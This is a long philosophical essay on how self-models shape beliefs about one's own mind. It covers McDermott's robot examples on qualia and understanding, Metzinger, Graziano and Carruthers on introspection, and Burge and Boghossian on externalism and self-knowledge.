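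This explains well how a machine could form a private concept without any private substance or inner theatre. I am less sure that the concept has to stay private. A child may first understand "within reach" only in terms of her own arm, and later learn to judge what is within her brother's reach by looking at his. That is the roundabout question again, but with practice it becomes an ordinary one. An engineer could also connect A's monitors to B's vision system. A's program would then sort B's states into the same twenty groups, and Sloman and Chrisley would have to say that it was no longer applying the same concepts. Whether the concepts are the same seems to depend on how we decide to count them.

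A concept like "7" can leave content out entirely. Perhaps A is in state 7 whenever it sees something yellow. An outside observer could discover this by comparing A's states with what is in front of its camera, and so could A. But A couldn't discover it by examining the twenty groups, because they only record which inner states are alike.

### Which abilities a self-model supplies

Using S correctly doesn't require a self-model, although the decision-maker will choose better moves if the tuner warns it about yellow light.

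The right kind of self-model lets a system represent S *as* a representation. The tuner's log does this and the delivery robot's table doesn't, so a self-model has to cover the system's reports and whether they are accurate. An inner state can refer to S fairly easily, because S is in the robot's memory and can be picked out like the locations in Sloman's example of memory addresses. The robot has no such direct access to pawns. Anderson and Perlis (2002) explain in *Symbol Systems* that for Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of a physical symbol system, an expression designates a thing if the system's behaviour depends on that thing. In this sense, symbols can designate both other symbols and processes that the system can carry out, which is why Anderson and Perlis think such a system could model itself.

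Whether the robot also knows what S stands for depends on what else is in the model. The tuner doesn't need this information to do its job. It has to detect when the vision system is wrong, and if the touch system also uses S for pawns, it can check whether the two systems produced the same symbol, which requires no information about chess.

But a robot that wants to use its camera's reports as evidence needs something more. From "the vision system reported S at x, y, z" and "the vision system is reliable in this light", it has to conclude that there is a pawn at x, y, z. It can do this with a general rule for removing the quotation marks, and with the same rule it can form a statement about what S stands for:

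STANDS-FOR("S", S)

The quoted S refers to the symbol, and the unquoted S refers to pawns. This is the inner version of saying that "Ralph" stands for Ralph. The formula has an advantage over the engineer's file, which pairs S with the English word "pawn". If someone retrained the robot so that S stood for rooks, the file would be wrong, but the formula would still be true because the unquoted S would also refer to rooks.

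The statement is true, but it may not seem to count as knowledge, because the robot could produce a true statement like it for any of its symbols by copying the symbol and adding quotation marks, without investigating anything. The robot also couldn't use it to tell *us* what S stands for unless something connected S with a public word. The statement is still useful, because the robot needs the corresponding inference to get from a report to a conclusion about the board.

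The robot can't learn from its self-model what makes S stand for pawns. The tuner learns a good deal about what causes S, including pawns, half-hidden bishops and yellow light, but theories of content differ on which causes matter and why. McDermott also holds that people can examine their own representations only so finely, and a robot's self-model would probably leave out much of the machinery too. A robot could store Millikan's theory and apply it to S, but it would have to judge the theory by its arguments, as philosophers do, because no amount of data about misread bishops would settle whether the theory was true.

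## How self-models filter beliefs about the mind

A robot whose self-model leaves out most of its machinery can't form beliefs about that machinery by introspection, and it can describe the rest only in the model's terms. In this sense, a self-model filters a system's beliefs about itself. It determines which internal events the system can have beliefs about, which concepts it applies to them, and at what point it can no longer explain them.

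Suppose the chess robot's camera delivers a million numbers. The vision system uses them to work out edges, then shapes, then the report that there is a pawn on a certain square. If only the shapes and the final report reach the self-model, the robot can believe that a piece looks like a pawn, but it can't believe anything about the edges. It may tell us that the piece looks like a pawn because the top is round, but it can't explain why the top looks round, even though an engineer could explain it in detail.

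McDermott describes this whole process in *Mind and Mechanism*, though he doesn't call it filtering. He defines being cognizant of something as having a representation of it that the self-model can access. The self-model reinterprets such representations as information about the system's own perceiving and acting, then passes the result on for use in reasoning.

Such a filter could hide a whole ability. McDermott imagines creatures on another planet who talk as well as we do but don't know that they can. One of them sees buffalo and goes to stand near a friend, and after a while the friend realises that buffalo are nearby. Both know that they move their lips and make noises, but they think the noises serve only social or sexual purposes. Their scientists might eventually decode the noises, but the creatures would still have no more direct awareness of language than we have of digestion.

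### Where the questions stop

McDermott argues that any creature that weighs options needs some values that it has no further reason for holding, because one that could really question everything would never act. In one example, a robot, M, is searching a burning house for a baby. The house's controller, C, which has orders to burn with the building, asks M why it is taking corridor A. M replies that there is less fire there. C then asks why M doesn't want to be destroyed. "Because I was designed that way" would give the cause of M's goal, but C is asking for M's reason for having it. M has no such reason and simply takes its own destruction to be bad.

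People eventually run out of reasons for their perceptual judgements too. An expert who judges a Rembrandt to be fake can list the features that revealed it, but hardly anyone can explain how they tell a high note from a low one. The ear's response causes the judgement, but the listener can only say that the notes sound different.

McDermott's main example is colour. He supposes that a robot has three colour filters like those in the human eye and judges which colours are alike much as people do. Its judgement that something is red comes about like this:

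1. Light from the object passes through the filters, which produce three numbers.
2. A comparator works out how similar this colour is to colours stored earlier.
3. Only the similarities go on to the parts of the robot that handle introspection and speech.
4. The robot says "red" if the colour is close enough to those of other things that people call red.

If we show the robot a painting in which some figures are solid red and others solid yellow, and ask how it knows which are red, it can say that the red ones look like other red things. If we ask what red things have in common, it can say only that they look alike, because the comparator didn't pass on the three numbers. As far as the robot can tell, red things share a simple quality that it recognises but can't analyse. Philosophers call such a quality a quale (plural qualia).

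If the robot had access to more of its machinery, its explanations would go further but would still stop somewhere. A robot that could introspect the numbers in binary form might explain that red is one string of digits and yellow is another. It could not then explain how it tells a 1 from a 0, except by saying that one of them seems "one-ish".

Many philosophers object that this leaves out the redness itself. McDermott answers that the robot needs only a *belief* in a quale, and that nothing in the machine has to be red, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. Stenberg calls the theory "quasi-eliminativist", but argues that what a self-model describes can be both a kind of illusion and real, like an object in a simulation. This dispute matters less for beliefs about the mind, because someone who believes in qualia can still accept that the robot would talk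 about its colours as we talk about ours. If so, our saying that red has an indescribable quality is weak evidence that it has one.

### Getting to know Reagan

In the 1983 panel discussion by Sloman and McDermott, a castaway who gathers facts about Reagan comes to feel that he knows the man and not just the name. McDermott doesn't say how a gradual process could produce such a sharp feeling, but a simple threshold would be enough. Suppose some monitor in the castaway's brain checks whether he has at least ten connected facts about a person and outputs only yes or no. He has five facts about Reagan on Monday, nine on Tuesday and eleven on Wednesday. On Wednesday he begins to feel that he knows who Reagan is, though the two facts he learned that day were no more revealing than the four he learned on Tuesday.

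The castaway's self-model also supplies his description of how he thinks about the man. His beliefs contain no information about his inner structures, and he takes himself to "directly apprehend" the man. Asked how he knows which man he has in mind, he will probably say that he just does, much as the robot just sees that the figure is red.

McDermott thinks this feeling makes people doubt that all knowledge could depend on symbols. They reason that someone who had only symbols wouldn't *really* be acquainted with anything, whereas they plainly are. He thinks their belief that they have something more than symbols comes from their self-model, so the argument is only as reliable as that model. This also bears on Searle's complaint that symbols mean nothing to a computer, since much of its appeal comes from the contrast with how meaning seems to us.

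Still, the castaway's feeling may mark a real change. When he sees Reagan on television, he gains the ability to recognise him, which no list of facts had given him, and this can happen in a moment. Bertrand Russell, who distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description, held that we are never acquainted with other people, only with such things as our own sensations. So it's possible that the feeling responds to something definite and only its description as direct contact is wrong, which is all McDermott's argument requires.

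### Where a belief in understanding comes from

The chess robot might have a similar monitor for its own symbols. Its self-model could contain a flag for each symbol, which is on whenever that symbol quickly calls up plenty of stored information. When the flag for a symbol S is on, the robot believes it understands what S means.

If an engineer now retrains the robot so that S stands for rooks, and S calls up information about rooks just as quickly, the flag stays on and the robot remains as confident as before that it grasps S. If the engineer instead leaves S alone and switches off the flag, the robot will report that S has lost its meaning but will play as well as before. In both cases, the robot's belief depends on the flag. A system's belief that it grasps a symbol could therefore come from its self-model and depend little on what the symbol means.

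Something like this happens to people. After someone says "pawn" aloud fifty times, the word begins to seem like a meaningless noise, though they could still explain it to a beginner. William James had the opposite experience when he inhaled nitrous oxide. He covered sheets of paper with phrases that seemed profound to him, but when he was sober he found that they were drivel.

The flag can still be informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot uses 80 of its symbols well and 20 badly. If every flag is always on, the robot's claim to grasp a symbol leaves the chance that it uses the symbol well at 80%. If the flags respond to ease of recall, they might be on for 76 of the symbols it uses well and 10 of those it uses badly. The chance for a flagged symbol is then 76 out of 86, or about 88%. How much evidence the robot's belief provides depends on what turns the flags on, and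 the robot can't find that out by consulting the flags.

Believing that one understands something doesn't seem to help make it true, although McDermott points out that some descriptions do create what they describe. A computer file may be stored as separate blocks scattered across a disk, which form a file only because another block describes how they fit together. He thinks the self is partly like this, because a creature that models itself as a single person will to some extent behave as one. But someone who feels sure they know what "nonplussed" means will use the word more freely, and their confidence won't make that use correct.

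### Metzinger: representations that go unnoticed

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives a different explanation of why thinking feels like direct contact. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a conscious representation transparent if the system can attend to its content but not to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Nothing then indicates to the system that it is dealing with a representation, so it takes itself to be in direct contact with the thing represented, much as someone watching a bird through a clean window doesn't notice the glass.

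Metzinger applies this to the self-model as well. People don't notice that they are using a model of themselves, so they take themselves to *be* what the model describes. He concludes that there are no selves, only self-models that systems fail to recognise as models. This conclusion goes further than McDermott's comparison with files.

The best evidence comes from illusions about the body. In 2007 Bigna Lenggenhager, Olaf Blanke, Metzinger and a colleague gave volunteers headsets showing their own backs, filmed from two metres behind. An experimenter stroked the back of each volunteer, who felt the strokes while seeing them land on the figure in front. Many felt as though that figure was their own body. The experimenters then removed the headsets, covered the volunteers' eyes, moved them backwards and asked them to return to where they had stood. The volunteers went too far, towards where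 the figure had appeared. The effect was weaker when the strokes they saw were out of time with those they felt.

The volunteers knew all along that they were watching a video, so a self-model can determine how things seem to a person without determining what the person concludes. But the experiment concerns the body, and Metzinger himself doesn't think thoughts are always transparent. When I work through a problem, I know that I'm having thoughts and that they could be wrong, but I don't notice anything about their vehicles. So transparency explains why someone who thinks of Reagan seems to encounter the man rather than a symbol, but it doesn't explain why they feel sure that they understand.

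### Graziano: a sketch of attention

Attention is the process by which the brain gives some signals more processing than others. In *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain controls attention with the help of a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it controls the arm with a simplified model of the arm. The attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals because that detail would be useless. It depicts attention as something without physical substance that can take hold of an object. According to Graziano, this is why people believe they have an inner awareness that seems nonphysical.

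Graziano's theory predicts that people should control their attention less well when they are unaware of what they are attending to. Andrew Wilterson, Graziano and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a cue that predicted where a target would appear. Volunteers who were aware of the cue learned to use it to shift their attention, even if they hadn't noticed that it was predictive. When the experimenters hid the cue from awareness, it still attracted attention, but the volunteers could no longer use it. This fits the theory, but it would also fit another explanation, that a cue which is easy to see is both more likely to reach awareness and easier to use.

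A 2019 experiment by Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues suggests that our model of attention is physically inaccurate. They asked people to judge how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell. When a picture of a face was looking at the tube, people's judgements shifted slightly, as if the gaze were pushing on it. The shift disappeared when the face wore a blindfold. Hardly any participants said they believed that anything comes out of the eyes. The experiment tested how people model *other* people's attention, so Graziano has to assume that we model our own in a similar way.

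If he is right, the castaway's feeling that he can think about Reagan whenever he likes may partly reflect a model of attention. The castaway can now attend to Reagan at will, and a schematic model would represent this as an ability to take hold of him. But a person can attend closely to a word in a language they don't know, so a model of attention can't be the only source of the belief that one understands.

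### Carruthers: reading one's own mind

Metzinger and Graziano both allow that people have some special information about what they are thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows much less. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people work out their own beliefs and decisions with the same faculty they use to work out everyone else's. This faculty receives only sensory information, which for him includes mental images, inner speech and bodily feelings, and it has to interpret that information. Someone who hears the words "Reagan was an actor" in inner speech, for example, interprets them as a sign that she is thinking about Reagan. On his view, we have more evidence about ourselves than others do because nobody else can hear our inner speech.

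According to Carruthers, the process seems direct because it is fast and unconscious, and because the faculty works on the simplifying assumption that people know their own minds. If someone thinks she wants tea, it is quicker to conclude that she does than to ask whether she might have misread herself.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments on confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of why they did something. Studies of child development provide separate support. If you show three-year-olds a box that normally holds sweets, let them find pencils in it, and then ask what they first thought was inside, many say "pencils". They are about as bad at predicting what another child will think is inside. When Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of false belief in 2001, they found that children learn to answer such questions about themselves and others at roughly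 the same age. A single faculty for both tasks would explain this. But asking children what they thought a minute ago tests memory as well as introspection, so a child might have good access to present beliefs and still fail.

On Carruthers's account, the self-model would receive only the sensory effects of a person's inner symbol for pawns, such as an image of a pawn or the word "pawn" in inner speech, and never the symbol itself. The belief "I'm thinking of a pawn" would be an interpretation of those effects. This would undermine introspective claims about meaning more than anything in Metzinger or Graziano. Carruthers's account also has more to explain than theirs, because people sometimes seem to know what they are about to say before any words or images arrive.

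### Can anything contradict a self-model?

McDermott says that a robot is "stuck" in its self-model when it introspects, and that it cannot doubt even beliefs that are entirely fictions of the model. Akman summarises the reason by describing the self-model as the source of everything one knows about oneself. If it were the only source, nothing could contradict it.

The belief in free will is a good test. McDermott argues that the robot beside the bomb can't predict its own escape by simulating itself, so it must mark R, its symbol for itself, as exempt from causal laws and treat its next action as still open. He thinks people do the same, and that this is all free will is. But he also believes that his own actions have causes like everything else. Either he has given up a belief that he says nobody can give up, or the belief persists despite what he knows, as a stick in water still looks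 bent to people who know it's straight. He is close to the second view, because he says the theory hasn't changed how he thinks about his actions. In that case, information that contradicts a self-model can't stop a person from using it.

Sometimes a self-model's mistake is corrected within seconds. As McDermott got better at a computer game in which a worm crawls through a maze, the worm seemed to slow down until he had plenty of time to steer. Then something unexpected would happen, and the worm would seem to speed up and crash before he could think. He concludes that he had never consciously controlled the worm, and that his self-model had attributed to "him" decisions that other parts of his brain had made.

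Comparing judgements can expose a mistake without a brain scan, even about colour, which seems a much safer case. Three shades of red, A, B and C, might each differ very slightly from the next, so that A and B look exactly alike, and so do B and C, yet A and C look different. If looking exactly alike meant sharing one simple quality, A would share it with B, and B with C, so A and C would look alike too.

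People have also inferred facts about their own colour vision that the comparator does not reveal. Nineteenth-century experiments showed that mixtures of three suitable coloured lights can match almost any colour, provided the experimenter may sometimes add one of the three to the colour being matched. The results supported Thomas Young's earlier proposal that the eye has three kinds of receptor, long before anyone could examine the pigments. The observers reported only which colours looked the same, which is the kind of judgement that McDermott's comparator lets through. His robot could reason from its similarity judgements in the same way, although McDermott says that it could not possibly give any answer beyond them.

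For some questions, the self-model may be the only evidence we have. One might be whether my red looks like your red, though McDermott thinks this comparison is meaningless because it concerns two separate self-models. But if nothing could contradict a belief, the lack of contradiction doesn't support it.

Beliefs about understanding don't have this protection, because understanding shows in what people can do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how they work. People based their first ratings on a feeling, and lowered them when their explanations failed. The same check would work on the castaway, who might feel that he knows who Reagan is and then find that he can't say what job Reagan does.

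### Does an illusion of understanding need meaning?

Critics can object that this explanation of the feeling of understanding assumes what it is supposed to explain. Someone under an illusion represents something as true when it isn't. If the castaway has the illusion of being directly acquainted with Reagan, then some state of his represents him as acquainted with Reagan. That state has content, because it is about two people and a relation between them. A theorist can't use self-models to show that no inner state is really about anything, because a self-model is made of states that are about the system.

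This is a good argument against treating all content as an illusion. It is a problem for Schweizer, who holds that people have only the impression that their thoughts are about things. He can reply that calling the impression mistaken is itself only a convenient description, but then it isn't clear what he is denying.

McDermott can accept the point, because on his view the most coherent interpretation of the self-model's symbols determines what they denote. So the castaway's belief that he knows who Reagan is can have content even if nothing in his head understands the symbols that make it up. An illusion of understanding then requires states with content, but not a prior understanding of those states. Searle would reject this, because he doesn't think an outside interpretation can give a state the kind of content a belief has.

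It is also hard to say what the illusion is in McDermott's account. The chess robot's flag comes on when S calls up plenty of information. On the most coherent interpretation, the flag may mean only "enough information for now", in which case it is usually correct and there is no illusion. The robot makes an error only when it goes on to conclude that it is in direct contact with pawns, or that no mere arrangement of symbols could do what it does. Most people never draw such conclusions until a philosophical question prompts them to. The everyday feeling of knowing who Reagan is may therefore be a fairly accurate signal, and the illusion may lie mainly in the theory people build on it.

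## Whether thinking a thought gives knowledge of its content

A person who thinks that water is wet seems to know immediately that she is thinking it. Her feeling of grasping the thought may come from her self-model, in which case the feeling proves little. But in 1988 Tyler Burge argued, without relying on this feeling, that some thoughts about one's own thoughts are true whenever anybody thinks them. He was responding to a problem he had helped create with his earlier argument that what people think depends partly on things outside them.

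### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Philosophers call this view content externalism, and the most famous argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. Oscar lives on Earth, his double Twin Oscar lives on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. Oscar uses "water" to refer to H2O, while Twin Oscar uses it to refer to XYZ. If the meaning of a word determines what it refers to, the two men mean different things by "water", even though they are internally the same in every relevant way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes Putnam's conclusion that meaning "just ain't in the head". Colin McGinn and Burge soon extended the argument from words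 to thoughts.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gives an example that doesn't require a second planet. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

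Now suppose the same man had lived the same life, with the same aches and the same words running through his head, among people who also used "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments. Burge argues that he would then have had no beliefs about arthritis, because he could hardly have picked up the concept. His beliefs would have been about a broader category, which philosophers have named "tharthritis", and his belief about his thigh could have been true. The content of his thoughts would have been different only because other people used a word differently.

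The real patient agreed with the doctor that he had been wrong about arthritis. This counts against the objection that he had the broader concept all along and merely used the wrong word for it, because then he should have said that he had meant something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) adds a real-life example. British and American speakers swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who can't tell the two salad leaves apart might be alike internally in every relevant way and still think about different leaves when each thinks that chicory is delicious.

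All these cases rely on intuitions that some philosophers don't share. But most theories that explain content by causes or biological function lead to externalism anyway. So does McDermott's view that the interpretation of a robot's symbols lies outside the robot.

### Why looking inward seems not to help

Paul Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the content of a thought depends on its relations to other things, nobody can discover the content by inspecting the thought. He gives the example of a country where all coins look and weigh the same, but a coin is worth five cents or ten depending on which mint made it. Nobody could tell what a coin was worth by inspecting it.

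People infer a real dime's value from the stamp on it, using what they know about how stamps and values go together. Boghossian thinks we don't know our own thoughts by inference. You might think, "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias", and know immediately that this is what you thought, before it has had any effect on your behaviour. He also argues that inference couldn't be the source of all such knowledge. If people need to know their reasons, they can infer that they have one belief only if they already know that they have another, and so on without end. Carruthers would answer that you do infer what you thought, from your inner speech.

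The chess robot is more like someone holding a real dime, because its symbol S has a fixed form that always goes with the same content as long as nobody retrains the robot. Boghossian avoided assuming that people have inner symbols like this because he thought the assumption would transform the problem. But a fixed form is only of limited help, since the robot would still have to know that this form goes with pawns, and it couldn't learn that from the form.

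Another response is to look for content that depends only on the thinker's internal state. In *The Components of Content* (1995), David Chalmers argues that a thought has such a "notional" content in addition to its ordinary content, and that this content has its own truth conditions. Oscar and Twin Oscar would share it. Their shared content might be roughly that the clear liquid in the local lakes is wet.

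Boghossian had already argued that the problem remains even if content depends only on internal facts. On the usual accounts, the internal facts that make a thought about water rather than gin are facts about its typical causes and effects. These are relations too, and nobody can discover them by examining a single thought. If he is right, Twin Earth illustrates a difficulty that nearly every current theory of content faces.

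### Burge's reply

Burge thinks it is a mistake to compare knowing your own thoughts with inspecting objects. Even in perception, people don't have to know the conditions that make their knowledge possible. You can see that there is a dime in your hand without first checking the neighbourhood for counterfeiters. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of notes on his argument, points out that this only removes an objection and doesn't explain how people know their thoughts.

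For the explanation, Burge goes back to Descartes, who held that nobody can be wrong in thinking "I am thinking". Burge's version specifies the content as well. Suppose Oscar judges:

I am thinking that water is wet.

This is a second-order thought, a thought about a thought. The thought that water is wet is the first-order thought. Oscar's judgement can't be false, for these reasons:

1. To make the judgement, Oscar has to think that water is wet, because this is part of the judgement. Similarly, nobody can write the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".
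2. That part has whatever content Oscar's surroundings, history and community give it. Call this content *c*.
3. The judgement takes its content from its parts, so what Oscar judges is that he is thinking *c*.
4. By step 1, he *is* thinking *c*.
5. So the judgement is true, whatever *c* happens to be.

The same reasoning applies on both planets:

| Thinker | Content of the first-order thought | What he judges that he is thinking |
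|---|---|---|
| Oscar | that water is wet | that water is wet |
| Twin Oscar | that twin water is wet | that twin water is wet |

To be mistaken about what he is thinking, Twin Oscar would have to judge that he was thinking about water while he was thinking about twin water. He can't make that judgement because he has no concept of water. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, the same external factors determine the contents of both his thought and his judgement about it.

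Burge included the words "with this very thought" in his examples to tie the judgement to the thought it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* describes the objection that a judgement's reference to itself ties it to itself but not to the first-order thought. The argument above doesn't need the phrase, since it relies only on one thought containing the other.

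"Thinking" here also means only having the content in mind in some way, so a person who judges "I am thinking that the moon is made of cheese" is right even if she doesn't believe it. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend far. Boghossian points out that "I *believe* that writing requires concentration" and "I fear that writing requires concentration" can both be false, because one can have the content in mind without believing or fearing it. "A moment ago I was thinking that writing requires concentration" can also be false. He considers this last kind of judgement the central one, since we usually have a thought before we notice what it was.

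Beliefs may be easier to know than this suggests. The philosopher Gareth Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the world, not your own mind. If you conclude that there will be a war, you can put "I believe that" in front of your conclusion. You are again already using the content you report, although the method can go wrong if you reach a conclusion too hastily to really believe it.

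Even so, a judgement that can't be false isn't automatically knowledge. If someone guesses that 7,919 is prime, her guess couldn't have been false, but she doesn't know that it's prime. Burge replies that people are entitled to rely on these judgements because critical reasoning requires it. They can't assess their reasons for a belief without knowing what those reasons are. Christopher Peacocke has asked whether the judgements can play this role in reasoning only because people are already entitled to them. Others say simply that the judgements are perfectly reliable. This distinguishes them from the guess, since a person who also guessed that 7,917 was prime would be wrong, whereas Oscar's method works for any thought he applies it to.

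### Moving Oscar in his sleep

Suppose that someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he doesn't notice. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O, but most externalists agree that it comes to refer to XYZ after he has spent years drinking XYZ and talking to other people about it. Because the change takes time, philosophers call this slow switching. In the simplest version, which Boghossian uses, Oscar's new concept replaces the old one.

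If the agency keeps moving Oscar back and forth, it is no longer far-fetched that he is thinking about twin water. Boghossian compares him to someone holding a dime in a town full of counterfeit money. She can't know that the dime is real unless she can rule out that it's fake, even if she has never heard about the counterfeits. Boghossian thinks that Oscar similarly has to rule out that he is thinking about twin water, and that he can't do so without evidence about where he is.

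Burge insists that Oscar knows what he is thinking at each moment. He concedes that if Oscar later learned about the switches and asked whether he had been thinking about water or twin water the day before, he might not know. Boghossian finds this combination very strange, and argues against it:

1. If Oscar knew before the switch what he was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, then he still knows it after the switch.
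2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, he doesn't know what he was thinking before it.
4. So he didn't know it before the switch either.

Critics have attacked every premise. Anthony Brueckner denies the first, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know that there is a barn nearby, and then enter a district where most of the "barns" are painted fronts. She remembers everything but no longer knows that there is a barn nearby. The switch might destroy Oscar's knowledge in the same way.

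Peter Ludlow once held that Oscar's memories change their content along with his words. On Twin Earth, his memory that people can drown in "water" is about twin water, and it remains true because people can drown in twin water too. But his memory that he found water delicious as a child, which was true on Earth, becomes false without anything happening to his brain. Brueckner considers this a kind of forgetting, which would make the second premise false.

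Burge rejects the third premise. He thinks memory normally preserves the old content, so Oscar can still think the same thought again and know that it was his, but he can't say whether it was about water or twin water. This diagnosis is plausible because the premise sounds true mainly when we take it to be about which of the two liquids he had in mind. A witness can likewise remember a man's face perfectly and still be unable to say which of two identical twins she saw.

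Sanford Goldberg's argument makes no assumptions about memory. Once Oscar learns about the switches, he knows that his words "water is wet" could express either of two thoughts. His judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" will still be true, but he can't work out which thought he is having by repeating the word "water". It would be odd to insist that he knows, in every sense, what he is thinking.

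None of this happens to ordinary people, so many externalists say we can ignore it, much as drivers can normally ignore fake barns. Ted Warfield adds that a possible case in which an externalist would lack self-knowledge doesn't show that anyone actually lacks it. Ludlow answers that milder switches are common. An American who moves to Britain may gradually come to mean something different by "chicory", and groups of philosophers use "pragmatism" for different, easily confused doctrines.

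Such a switch can lead to mistakes in reasoning. Suppose Oscar's memory has preserved his old concept of water, but his word "water" now refers to XYZ, and he reasons: "The water in my grandmother's well tasted of iron. There is water in this glass. So this glass contains the same kind of liquid as my grandmother's well." Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Oscar could correctly judge what he was thinking at each step and never notice the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the worry that self-knowledge which can't prevent simple mistakes in logic is "hollow". Such mistakes also weaken Burge's claim that critical reasoning entitles people to these judgements, since checking an argument requires knowing whether two thoughts are about the same thing.

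### Proving from an armchair that there is water

Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalism and privileged access together would give people too *much* knowledge. His argument has a simple form:

1. If Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then water exists.
2. Oscar is thinking that water is wet.
3. So water exists.

An externalist apparently learns the first premise by reflecting on Twin Earth, and Oscar knows the second by introspection. Oscar could then work out that the world contains water without examining his surroundings. Since this is absurd, McKinsey concludes that externalism and this kind of introspective access can't both be right. Alex Byrne points out that the argument threatens only the idea that Oscar has a special method of knowing his thoughts, so Oscar might still know them better than anyone else does.

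Many externalists reply that nobody can know the first premise by reflection alone. The Twin Earth story assumes that the right kind of contact with water is enough for having thoughts about water, not that it is necessary. Burge suggests that someone in a world without water could acquire the concept by forming a theory about H2O molecules. Jessica Brown and Boghossian therefore revised the argument. They argue that if Oscar knows no chemistry, he must have got the concept either from water or from a community that already had it, and that it would still be absurd for him to know by reflection alone that one or the other exists. But they would have to show that there are no other ways to acquire the concept.

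Boghossian's example of Dry Earth also helps the externalist, although he uses it against externalism. On Dry Earth, what people take for water is a hologram. If Dry Oscar reflects on his word "water" just as Oscar does, he will conclude that he couldn't think that water is wet unless water existed. That conclusion is mistaken if his word still expresses some thought. Oscar's reasons are no better than Dry Oscar's, so Oscar would have to investigate his surroundings to know the first premise. McKinsey could answer that Dry Oscar isn't thinking anything, but this is hard to believe of someone who regularly uses the word "water" in conversation and in making plans.

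Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept both premises but deny that the argument gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. If a woman reads noon on her watch and concludes that it is noon and that her watch is therefore right, she hasn't learned whether the watch is accurate. Davies and Wright think that Oscar likewise already assumes that water exists when he accepts the premises. They seem right about the watch, but their view makes Oscar's knowledge of his own thought depend on an assumption about the world that he hasn't checked. Wright answers that people may rely on such assumptions until they have a reason to doubt them. His critics reply that a right to assume, without looking, that water exists is too close to the absurd result everyone wanted to avoid.

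Some philosophers give up the special access instead. Pierre Jacob wrote that he found externalism more plausible than any view of introspective self-knowledge, and that traditional claims about introspection shouldn't decide which theory of content we accept. But the first reply makes giving up special access unnecessary, at least for the narrow class of judgements that Burge defends.

### Using a content and explaining it

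Burge's argument shows that Oscar uses a content correctly when he thinks about his own thought, but not that he can tell the content from others or say what fixes it. For example, before he sees the doctor, the arthritis patient can judge, "I am thinking that my arthritis has spread to my thigh". He is right about what he is thinking, even though the doctor will have to correct his explanation of what arthritis is.

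Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, similarly argues that Burge's approach shows how someone can know *that* she is thinking that "water is wet", but not yet how she can know *what* she is thinking. Whether a person counts as knowing what something is depends on why we want to know. "Jam" is a good answer if we ask what is in the jar at breakfast, but not at a competition for plum growers. "I am thinking that water is wet" is a good answer if a sceptic asks Oscar whether he can be certain of anything, but not if the secret agency asks him which planet's liquid he has in mind.

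The thought "I am here" works the same way. A hiker who is completely lost can think it and be right, but it won't help her get home. She needs something like the red dot on a map, which connects "here" with a place that the map also shows in relation to other places. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) compares a mind's way of locating itself in its own model of the world to such a dot. Oscar's judgement about his thought is like "I am here" without the map. To connect it with H2O rather than XYZ, he would need chemistry and some knowledge of his own history.

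The chess robot can make the same kind of judgement. Suppose it can build this formula, where R is its symbol for itself:

THINKING(R, now, S)

If S stands for pawns, the formula means that the robot is thinking of pawns, and building the formula makes it true in Burge's weak sense. With quotation marks around S, the formula would mean only that the symbol was active, which could be true even if S stood for nothing.

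The unquoted version would still be true if an engineer retrained the robot so that S stood for rooks, and so would the rule that "S" stands for S. Brueckner similarly observes that "'water is wet' expresses the thought that water is wet" is true whichever liquid Oscar's word "water" refers to. Oscar therefore can't learn from the sentence which liquid that is.

A robot could quote S, use it correctly and make true judgements about its own thoughts with it, and still be unable to explain it. Cummins requires a theory of meaning to explain understanding. If these abilities were enough for understanding, nearly any theory would meet that requirement, because Burge's argument works no matter what fixes the content of S. But his argument can't show that S has content in the first place, so it doesn't answer Searle.

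The guarantee also depends on how the robot produces its judgement. Suppose that the robot's self-model doesn't reuse S but has a separate symbol, T, which a monitor switches on when it detects S. The robot's speech program translates T as "I'm thinking of a pawn". The monitor might switch T on by mistake when S is inactive, and the speech program, like the engineer's file, would be out of date if S came to stand for rooks. Both designs could produce the same sentence, but only the one that reuses S has the protection that Burge describes. To tell which design a robot has, we would have to examine how it produced the sentence, or change what S stands for and see whether the report changed too.

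## What human introspection reveals about inner symbols

The evidence about human introspection is less direct than what an engineer could get from the chess robot, because nobody can change what a person's inner symbols stand for and see whether her reports change too. In his 1989 book, Cummins describes an old theory that a person who sees a red ball has an idea that is itself red and round, and that the idea represents the ball because it shares these properties. Berkeley and Hume pointed out that she can't see this resemblance, because she would have to compare the idea with the ball, and she has no view of the ball apart from her ideas of it. Cummins replies that this is at most a problem about knowledge. People can't see their representations at all, so their failure to notice a resemblance doesn't show that there is none.

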